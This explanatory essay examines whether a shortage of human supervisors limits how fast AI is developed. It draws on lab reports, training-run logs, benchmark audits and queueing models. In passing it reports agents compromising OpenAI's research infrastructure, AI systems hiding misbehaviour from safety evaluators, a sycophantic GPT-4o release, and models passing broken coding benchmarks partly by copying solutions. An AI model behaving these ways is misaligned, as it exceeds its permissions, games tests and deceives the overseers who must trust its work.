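# Human supervision as a limit on the pace of AI development

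## What work do people still do in building AI systems?

Human supervision of AI development is the skilled work of directing, checking, correcting and approving what AI systems do while they help build or maintain other AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of the building themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. People there still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and drop approaches that aren't working.

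The pace of AI development may be limited by how fast human supervisors can work. A supervisor here is a person with enough expertise to judge whether an AI system's work is right and to fix it when it is wrong. If supervisors are the bottleneck, a shortage of them holds down total output, and adding more of the other inputs increases it only a little.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts as it works through data. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps, without a person directing each step. Training models and running agents both take computing power, or compute. Researchers use experimental compute for trial training runs, which test an idea before they use it in a large model. Inference compute is for running existing models, whether they answer customers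 or write research code. A laboratory may have enough inference compute for many agents to propose experiments, but no spare machines to run those experiments on.

### From research idea to deployed product

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. All of them expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two thought that agents would write and run experiments from a plain-language description in that time, while two others expected little more than better coding assistants. Even the optimistic forecasts now look cautious about the date. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes its own system as an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher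 a few days. The interviewees more accurately predicted the order in which tasks would be automated, as the progress of a single model from idea to product makes fairly clear.

Somebody first has to choose an idea, such as a change to the model's design or a new way of scoring its answers. Agents can propose ideas and rank them. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour in a working session, showing various models only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, to the human choice in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model may be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is lost, then, and still a poor substitute for one who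 is not. At OpenAI people set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce. (A plan takes fewer words than a program, so this fraction probably understates the agents' part in planning.)

Agents can write artificial training examples and filter existing collections, but it is hard to know in advance which data will help. *State of play of AI progress* (2025), a post in the newsletter Interconnects, reports that the developers of the model Tülu 3 found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics and reasoning. The post describes this as a lucky find, and as typical of research that depends on exploring data and building intuition. The post predates the current generation of agents, but Anthropic's 2026 account still lists research taste and judgement as an area where people have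 the advantage.

Writing training code has changed most. An engineer sets the goal, the agent works out the method and writes and runs the code, and the engineer reviews the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. People set the goal and the checks beforehand, and the company cautions that the speed-up does not carry over to real training.

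Agents can also run whole series of experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of this gap, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People provided the problem and the scoring rubric. This took them little time but was important, because the rubric let the agents check for themselves whether an attempt had worked. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

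If an idea passes its trials, people decide whether to build it into the main training run, the large computation that produces the new model. A person or an AI system must then watch the run for faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this as tricky work that relies on heuristics and improvised interventions, and finds only limited data on how well AI systems help with it. The laboratories' own anecdotes are favourable. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

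Developers then train the model further on feedback. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts tasks, and developers adjust its numbers based on the score for each attempt. AI systems can supply both the tasks and the scores, while people decide what deserves a high score and look for faults that the scores do not reflect. For example, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic towards its users, and the people in charge did not catch this before release. Interconnects cites this case and expresses doubt that AI supervision could watch for such a fault.

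Before release, agents can run tests and search the results for patterns. People choose which dangers to test for and judge whether to believe the results. This judgement may become harder, because Chan and colleagues note that AI systems that try to hide misbehaviour make it difficult to tell whether safety is improving. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

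After release, the service has to be monitored and repaired. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Monitoring now also covers the agents that build the systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that at Anthropic an automated monitor screens every agent action on the most-used internal platform before it takes effect, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

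In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the AI system completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. Anthropic applied the scale to its own research and development and put 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026 and none at level 5, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

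Another common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and an agent may finish far sooner. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintains the best-known series. In Anthropic's summary, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. At a 50% success rate, half of the attempts at that length fail, so somebody has to check which ones succeeded. Epoch AI adds that METR's tasks omit much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

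### Three kinds of supervision

People use "oversight" for nearly all the human work above. The term covers three activities that would end under quite different conditions, and an argument about one often fails for the others.

Corrective work is supervision needed to keep the output from being wrong. For example, a researcher redirects an agent that has misread the problem or is pursuing a dead end. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. At most that share depended on corrective work, because a researcher may also step in to save time or because the goal has changed. Corrective work shrinks as agents improve, and it ends for a given task when an agent does as well alone as with help.

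Quality control means checking output that is usually right. An engineer might read a hundred proposed changes to find the two that would break something. This can remain worthwhile long after corrective work has ended, because a rare fault may be very expensive. But once human reviewers catch nothing that automated checks miss, their reviews only add delay. At present, neither people nor machines are close to catching everything. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its code, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through.

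Authority is the power to approve or stop work, and it does not depend on anyone's error rate. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to deploy. It did so because it judged its safeguards inadequate, not because it had a backlog of unread code. People could keep the same power over a model that never made a mistake, much as a legislature votes on a budget that it could not have drafted. A model could therefore stop needing human correction and quality control while people still chose to keep authority over it. They would also choose how much delay to impose, from the time it takes to sign an approval to an indefinite halt.

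The separation is less clear in practice, because people need knowledge to use authority well. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They warn that researchers who stop working hands-on could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code needed to identify errors. Much of that knowledge comes from corrective work. If agents no longer need correcting, the people who still have the right to stop them may gradually lose the ability to tell when to do so. This is one way to create what Chan and colleagues call an oversight gap, in which AI development gets less oversight than it needs.

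### The strong claim and the weak claim

The best-known early argument about machines that build machines gives human supervisors no role. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition removes the need for human input, because a machine that is better at everything is also better at choosing ideas and finding its own mistakes, and would not have to wait for a person. Good's argument does not cover the current stage of AI development, in which machines are better than people at some of the work and worse at the rest.

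AI 2027 forecasts that AI systems will speed up AI research many times over within a few years. Interconnects argued that research is too messy for this. A commenter replied that the forecast requires only AI systems that are better than people at AI research as a whole, including the messy parts. The reply seems logically sound, but it doesn't address how long people will have to do the messy parts before then, or how much that will slow research.

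Drawing on his experience of large software projects, Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take time to learn the system, and the people already doing the work have to teach them. Managers must also divide the tasks again, and everyone has more people to keep informed, since the number of pairs rises from three among three programmers to forty-five among ten. In a passage that Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* reproduces, Brooks concluded that the enlarged team would deliver a worse product, and deliver it later, than the original three people would on a revised schedule. He also called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", as the encyclopaedia article *Brooks's law* records, and it concerns late projects, not growing laboratories in general. But it applies with some force to supervisors, whose value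 lies in knowing the system, so a laboratory that runs short of them cannot fix the shortage in a month by hiring more.

The claim that human supervision limits AI progress has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that progress can go no faster than supervisors can work. The weak version is that a shortage of supervisors slows progress by some measurable factor. If agents keep improving while the number of supervisors stays fixed, the strong version implies that progress soon stops speeding up, while the weak version implies that it keeps speeding up, but by less than the agents' own output would suggest.

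The strong claim that human supervision limits the pace of AI development assumes that every advance requires some supervision and that an hour of supervision can cover only a limited amount of AI work. The second assumption already looks doubtful. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, each engineer or researcher now steers far more work than before. There may be a limit to how much work one person can steer, but nobody has shown where it is.

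There is at least a mechanism behind the weak claim. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people's work takes up a tenth of a project's time and agents finish everything else instantly, the project runs only ten times as fast. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a new bottleneck as staff pushed more code through the organisation.

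The overall factor is much less certain, and some of the most quoted figures are forecasts. In AI 2027, as the commenter on Interconnects summarises it, AI research becomes about 5 times as fast when AI systems take over all research engineering, and about 25 times as fast when they take over all of the research. The difference is roughly how much speed the forecasters think is lost by leaving the remaining work to people. The commenter, who defends the scenario as plausible, expects automating the engineering to make research only about 3 times as fast. The loss could also be close to zero wherever another input is scarcer. OpenAI describes compute as a further limit on progress that may grow in importance as other bottlenecks ease, and a laboratory whose researchers already wait for machines would gain little from one more supervisor.

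## How much human labour does it take to keep an AI system working?

Upkeep is the recurring work of debugging, retraining and testing that keeps an existing AI system working. It competes with new research for the same people. If every system takes up a fixed share of an expert's week, a fixed staff can maintain only a limited number of systems, however much code their agents write. The published records mostly count interventions rather than hours, so they can't be used to measure that share, but they give a fair idea of which tasks have stopped taking up people's time since 2021.

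### Why working systems go wrong

Ordinary software does what its code specifies, and mostly keeps working if nobody changes the code or its surroundings. A machine learning system also depends on the data it learned from, which its engineers only partly control. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), engineers at Google, describe the consequences in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, using Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor of "technical debt" for the later cost of building software quickly. They had found machine learning systems fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain.

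Some of the labour comes from changes in the outside world. Suppose an engineer picks by hand the score above which a spam filter blocks a message. When the filter retrains on newer mail, its scores may shift, and the old cut-off then blocks the wrong messages. A company with many filters has many cut-offs to reset. Estimates of how a language model behaves can also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a system card (the report that a laboratory publishes with a new model), describes a trial on real conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI cautions that the resulting estimates hold for one point in time, because user traffic and its own processing systems change.

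The parts of a system also depend on one another in ways that nobody has written down. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so a shift in one can alter how much the others count. If one model's scores have always run too high, a second model that uses them will have learned to compensate, and it will get worse when somebody corrects the first. The people who make the correction may not know that the second model exists, since engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is convenient. Keeping a frozen copy of the old scores avoids this problem, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain it.

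This account is based on practical experience and includes no measurements of labour. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that their metaphor provides no strict metric that a team could track over time. Their examples also come largely from systems such as advertising and spam filters, whose inputs engineers select one by one. A language model takes raw text as input, so some of those chores have gone. The entanglement probably remains, because all of a language model's abilities depend on the same set of numbers.

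When something goes wrong, the symptom often doesn't reveal the cause. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs in which the calculation suddenly returns a value that is not a number. This can be caused by bad data, a bug in the code, or a chip that miscalculates without reporting an error. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, engineers traced 41 illegal memory accesses, a type of crash, to their own code and another 21 to the infrastructure. A fault in the training objective is even harder to notice, because a run with no technical faults can produce a model that flatters its users, as one version of GPT-4o did.

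### From OPT-175B to Llama 3

The best public evidence on this labour comes from training runs, before a system is finished. Meta has documented two of them in enough detail to compare. Between November 2021 and January 2022 it trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 992 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. According to the reference page *OPT-175B*, the on-call engineers left a 114-page logbook, and the machines were doing useful training for only an estimated 52 to 59% of the time.

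Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, engineers paused the training run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones, and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. More than 100 machines were removed in all. From the difference between the number of machines removed and the number of manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimate that another 70 or more restarts happened automatically.

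The other cause, sudden rises in the loss, took more judgement to handle. The loss measures the model's prediction error and should fall steadily during training, but in this run it sometimes shot up. The team found that it could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the model. Choosing the checkpoint took skill, and the engineers looked for one where two internal measurements still seemed healthy. They also tried a different optimisation method partway through, saw progress stall, and switched back. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team had already abandoned one full-scale run, number 11, after watching its measurements. The team recorded the intent behind each experiment as well as the numbers, so that whoever made the next decision would know why the last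 one was made.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers still usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because the existing software frameworks lacked automatic recovery.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports much less manual intervention. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days the run stopped 466 times, 47 of them planned. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions. People had to intervene significantly only three times; automation handled the rest, and useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. That is about one intervention for every 295,000 days of GPU time, compared with one for every 1,800 on OPT-175B. The comparison overstates the gain because it sets "significant" interventions on Llama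 3 against manual restarts on OPT-175B, which is a looser standard, and because it leaves out the labour of building the automation.

Two things changed between OPT-175B and Llama 3. Engineers automated the response to hardware failure. Their software recorded every communication between GPUs, timed out stalled connections, and ranked the most likely causes when one slow machine was holding up thousands of others, so that a person had only a few to investigate. Instability during training, which had demanded the most skill on OPT-175B, also largely went away, because of better methods rather than automation. Meta's training recipe for Llama 3 produced few spikes in the loss, and engineers did not have to intervene to correct them.

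*Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that when the Salamandra models were trained on a brand-new computing cluster, somebody still had to submit a new job by hand after every error. It adds that settings in the cluster's scheduling software can reduce this work.

### Recovering before anyone knows the cause

ByteDance's report, the closest recent counterpart to Meta's, covers far more jobs. Over three months, its platform recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Roughly 40,000 of these incidents produced a clear error message or similar sign of the problem. Another 6,000 or so were harder to diagnose, such as jobs that hung. In the remaining 9,582, people deliberately stopped a job to change its code or data.

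Wan and colleagues designed their system, ByteRobust, to isolate a fault quickly without first identifying it. When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what the processes on each machine were doing, finds the outliers, and replaces the whole group of machines those outliers share. On a 9,600-GPU job, a group may contain eight machines, of which one or two are typically faulty. If tests find nothing wrong, ByteRobust restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the restart fails, it undoes the latest code changes. If training then resumes, the teams responsible for those changes examine their code while the run continues. On a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the elapsed time went to productive training.

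In one incident, ByteRobust removed six machines from a stuck run and replaced them with spares. Engineers then needed several days of background testing to establish that two of the six had defective processors. The diagnosis took expert time, but the run continued in the meantime. Labour that doesn't delay other work doesn't limit output until the backlog becomes a problem.

Some faults leave the machines idle while engineers diagnose them. Before ByteDance had its diagnostic tools, engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand. The worst cases are silent miscalculations, which one machine can spread to all the others through the shared updates to the model. Engineers needed over eight hours of stress testing to find the source of one, and in ByteDance's experience the chip maker's diagnostic tool detects only 70% of them. The diagnostic tools also need maintenance.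 One of them slowed a training run by removing a setting that had kept the chips at a fixed speed.

New training methods also bring new failures. ByteDance had several code failures after it first introduced a feature for training on long texts. Reinforcement learning needed further work because some machines generate the model's attempts while others update the model, and a recovery system has to treat them differently. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes its system as the first to cover all of these roles. In an extreme test, the system kept a small model's mathematics training productive for 80% of the time, a figure 20% higher than ByteRobust's. Automated upkeep therefore seems to trail new training methods by a year or more, and people do the work in the meantime.

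### Can AI models do the diagnosis?

Most of the automation so far follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault takes a different skill, which a language model might provide. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system in which a language model read the logs after a crash. They object that logs alone are a poor guide to faults that leave no clear message, which take experts longest.

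Anthropic's results are more encouraging but uneven. Claude quickly diagnosed the crashing training jobs, which is the kind of work the OPT-175B engineers did by hand, but this is a success the company chose to describe. Anthropic checked its automated code reviewer more systematically and found that it would have missed most of the bugs behind earlier incidents. The tasks differ, since tracing a crash starts from a known failure, while the reviewer had to detect faults before anything had failed.

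OpenAI's system cards include a test that comes closer to the problem, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which consists of internal research and engineering faults that delayed the company's own projects. Faults qualify because they caused delays, whether or not a model later solved them, so the test avoids some of the selection bias in a laboratory's anecdotes. It probably still leaves out faults that OpenAI's staff never solved, because somebody must know the cause of a fault to grade an answer.

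Testing a wrong diagnosis can take a lot of machine time, even if a model produced the diagnosis in seconds. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large training jobs start up, describes what happens when the loss rises for unknown reasons. Engineers stop the job, return to a checkpoint from before the rise, and restart several times while they debug, tying up the machines each time. If a model suggests ten plausible causes and nine are wrong, it might save an engineer some thought and still waste a day of a cluster's time.

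### The tests need repair too

Laboratories rely on tests to decide whether a model has improved or got worse, and those tests go wrong too. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. A model must add a feature so that a set of tests passes, without breaking anything that already worked. In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

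Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. Lenient tests and copying would each explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

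The audit took a fair amount of skilled labour. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, running the tests and inspecting the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement, identifying 200 broken tasks. Separately, OpenAI trained experienced software engineers on the benchmark and had five of them review each flagged task. That made 1,430 reviews, not counting further review of disagreements. The engineers formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and identified 249 broken tasks.

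The agents, with one researcher making the final judgement, flagged four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers, with presumably a small fraction of the human time. The largest difference was in tests that checked too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Such a test produces no failure to investigate, and a reviewer has to know what a complete solution would contain to see what is missing.

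Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. This lower figure needn't conflict with OpenAI's, because a task with a lenient test is broken but still solvable. The post's author reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

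The software that runs the tests also needed repairs. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it found and fixed several faults in the software during the first large runs. Even when the tests are sound, the results need interpreting. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

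### Which upkeep still needs an expert?

Laboratories have most fully automated the upkeep whose results can be checked automatically, such as whether a training job is running again or whether a machine gives the right answer to a known calculation. In 19 large runs at ByteDance, replacing a machine, trying again or undoing a code change resolved 64% of failures. Only 1.23% needed the elaborate replay procedure that ByteRobust uses for unknown faults.

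Experts are still needed where someone must first decide what counts as working. During the Llama 3 run, the developers added more mathematics and non-English text to the training data and cut back on data they had come to consider lower quality. After the main run, they noticed that the examples for further training contained too many emojis and apologies, and wrote rules to correct this. No automatic alert would have flagged these problems if they had left the data alone. Auditing a benchmark and watching for sycophancy require the same kind of work.

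Much of this remaining labour improves systems that would keep running without it. ByteRobust can install a code change on 16,384 GPUs in about a minute, compared with nearly thirteen minutes to restart the whole job, but engineers still write the change and decide whether it is worth making. Their successive changes raised computing efficiency by 25% in one large run and 58% in another. A laboratory short of experts could postpone such changes and accept a slower run, which fits the weak claim about human supervision better than the strong one. It would find it much harder to postpone diagnosing a silent miscalculation or repairing a test it was about to base a release on.

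## How does a fixed supply of supervisors limit growth?

A laboratory with a fixed number of supervisors can keep growing as long as each hour of supervision supports more and more AI work. Several things could prevent that, and the result could be a cap on the speed of a single project or an end to growth altogether. Laboratories publish few of the quantities involved, so most of the arithmetic has to use illustrative numbers.

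### The share of the work that stays human

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If people do a share s of the work at their old speed, and AI systems do the rest k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose that humans still do 10% of a project's work and agents do the rest 20 times as fast. The human part still takes 10% of the original time and the agents' part takes 4.5%, so the project finishes in 14.5% of the time, a 6.9-fold speed-up. Doubling the agents' speed to 40 times raises this only to 8.2-fold, because human work already takes up more than two-thirds of the project's duration. Even infinitely fast agents would give no more than a 10-fold speed-up, or 1/s, where s is the share of work done by humans.

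The overall speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work the agents do. If they only write code, and coding was 20% of the project, the same 20-fold speed-up makes the whole project just 1.23 times as fast.

The argument goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, a share that had barely changed in ten years. He thought engineers might halve that share but would almost certainly not cut it to a third of its size. Because this work had to be done in sequence, he estimated that adding processors could multiply throughput by at most five to seven. He conceded that engineers had overcome earlier bottlenecks one after another, but thought it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next, because any easy one would already have been removed.

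Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a bigger machine usually take on a bigger problem. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors. The sequential part took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time, which by Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up to about 200. The group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 because it had enlarged the simulations to fit the machine, while sequential steps such as loading the program took no longer.

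A laboratory could escape Amdahl's ceiling in the same way if each project needed a fixed amount of human work, however large the project. As another illustration, suppose a team still spends 10% of its time on human work and fills the other 90% with agents that work 20 times as fast. It would get through 18.1 times as much work as before. Choosing a research goal may take a fixed amount of work, but reading code takes more work as the amount of code grows.

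Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort generally grows with the size of the task. His model treats a task as a long series of decisions, a constant fraction of which are novel, meaning the agent can't predict what the person wants. People have to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces, all of which takes effort in proportion to the number of decisions. Liang simulated tasks of up to 5,000 decisions, 30% of them novel. More capable agents cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task twice as long still took about twice the effort.

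Liang acknowledges that his model assumes human effort is proportional to task size. The simulation therefore shows what follows from this assumption, but is not evidence for it. The relationship would weaken if one high-level instruction settled many later decisions, or if automatic tests replaced inspection. It could fail altogether if agents learned what a person wanted while doing the task, which Liang considers the most likely way for the model to be proved wrong.

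Even the agents' part of the work may speed up less than their number suggests. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports how long teams of different sizes took to finish the same tasks. Tasks whose steps depended on one another gained almost nothing from extra agents. Tasks with independent parts gained the most, but still fell well short of the maximum speed-up that Amdahl's law allows. A laboratory might need far more than 20 agents to do that part of the work 20 times as fast.

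### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers studied this question long before language-model agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. If a robot runs alone for N minutes and then needs I minutes of attention, the fan-out is N/I + 1. For example, if a coding agent runs for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of its supervisor's time, the supervisor can spend 5 minutes on each of 11 other agents while it runs, so one person can keep 12 agents going.

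Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested a close variant of the formula in 2004, using simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. People competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, and people kept an average of only 1.5 of them moving. With robots that planned a path around nearby obstacles, the average rose to 5.1, and to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. The attention each robot needed barely changed, as the formula predicts if all the robots have the same controls. However, Olsen and Wood calculated that attention from the fan-out and the running time instead of measuring it directly, so the result shows only that the data are consistent with the formula.

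Their experiments also suggest that 12 agents is optimistic. Supervisors spend part of their time working out which robot needs help and remembering what it was doing, and both get harder with more robots. In one series of races, the calculated effort per interaction was 39% higher when people ran 4.4 robots than when they ran 1.6. Olsen and Wood also measured how long a robot could run unattended, and people consistently intervened sooner than that. Some saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early, and others didn't trust it to sort out small problems. A model's time horizon is probably a poor guide to N for the same reason, since few supervisors would leave an agent alone for the full length of a task that it fails half the time.

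Faster agents don't necessarily help. When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, fan-out (the number of robots one person can control at once) fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because a faster robot runs into problems sooner. An agent that works twice as fast will need attention about twice as often, so its supervisor can run roughly half as many agents and gets about the same amount of work done. When attention is the bottleneck, output depends on how much useful work an agent does between interruptions, however long that takes.

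Longer runs don't necessarily let a supervisor handle more agents. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the time a robot can run alone and the attention it needs are not independent. They give the example of a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run unaided for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than the operator saves. With AI agents, the extra work is more likely to be checking. Suppose the illustrative agent now runs for 550 minutes and produces ten times as much for its supervisor to read, which takes 50 minutes. The fan-out is 550/50 + 1, which is still 12, so the supervisor gets longer stretches without interruption but can't take on another agent.

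Longer agent runs free up supervisors if the time needed to check the work grows more slowly than the amount of work. The scoring rubric in Anthropic's AI safety project had this effect because it let the agents check their own attempts.

Better reliability also helps, and by more than Liang suggests. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, somebody has to check the work every 22 steps. By Liang's formula, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time needs a check only every 223 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore cuts the number of checks to about a tenth, whereas Liang says that the need for checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve. The number of checks still grows with the length of the task.

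### Waiting for review

The fan-out formula assumes that agents take turns, so that none needs attention while the supervisor is busy with another. In practice their requests arrive irregularly and a queue forms. In the simplest model of a queue, work arrives at random and a single server handles it in order, taking longer over some items than others. The average time an item spends waiting and being served is

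average delay = 1 / (clearing rate − arrival rate)

As an illustration, a team of reviewers can be treated as one server that can clear 10 changes a day. When 8 changes arrive each day, a change takes half a day on average from submission to approval. When 9.5 arrive, it takes two days. A 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay, even though the reviewers are still idle 5% of the time, because they can't save the idle hours of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. Above 10 arrivals a day, there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing. At 12, it grows by about two changes a day.

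Slow review delays work more when each change depends on the previous one. If ten changes each need approval before the next can start, review takes five days in total at the lower arrival rate and twenty at the higher one. Agents working on independent changes can do other work while they wait, so slow review delays them much less.

Supervisors may therefore be more useful when they are not fully occupied. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of people who controlled independent robots, and their simulations suggested that operators may be more effective below maximum capacity. A laboratory that wanted its supervisors busy only 80% of the time would give each of them nine or ten of the agents in the example, rather than 12.

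Too many submissions can also reduce how much work gets approved. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) makes this point about chip design, where agents can generate more variants than engineers or testing tools can inspect. In the simple queue, extra submissions only lengthen the wait, and the reviewers still clear 10 changes a day. But approvals fall if the reviewers also have to sort through the submissions. Suppose the team has 480 minutes of review time a day and a full review takes 48 minutes. If 40 submissions arrive and each takes 3 minutes to sort, the team has time left for only 7.5 full reviews. With 100 submissions, it has time for fewer than four.

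A laboratory can avoid this by limiting what agents submit or having software sort it. Reviewers might also skim, which would keep the queue short but let more faults through.

### The upkeep ceiling

A reviewer finishes with a change once it is approved, but upkeep comes back every year. Suppose that a laboratory's supervisors have H hours a year between them, that adding a system takes b hours, and that maintaining one takes m hours a year. Let N now stand for the number of systems. Upkeep takes mN hours, and the supervisors can spend whatever is left on new systems:

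dN/dt = (H − mN) / b

Growth stops when upkeep takes all the supervisors' hours, which happens at N = H/m. For example, 100 supervisors who each work 1,800 hours a year provide 180,000 hours a year. If adding a system takes 300 hours and maintaining one takes 60 hours a year, the ceiling is 3,000 systems. The laboratory starts by adding systems at a rate of 600 a year, but growth slows as upkeep leaves fewer hours for adding more. The time constant, b/m, is five years, so the gap to the ceiling shrinks by 63% every five years. Starting with no systems, the laboratory has about 1,900 after five years and 2,600 after ten.

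The effort needed to add a system, b, does not affect the ceiling. If agents halve b, the laboratory reaches the same ceiling of 3,000 systems in half the time, whereas if they halve the upkeep per system, the ceiling rises to 6,000. Automatic recovery from hardware faults, of the kind Meta and ByteDance have built for training runs, may therefore matter more in the long run than faster coding, even though it produces nothing new.

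The ceiling limits the number of systems in service, but a laboratory's capability can keep rising if it replaces old systems with better ones. For example, a laboratory could stop at 2,000 systems, spend 120,000 hours a year on their upkeep, and use the remaining 60,000 hours to build 200 replacements.

### When better systems take fewer human hours to build

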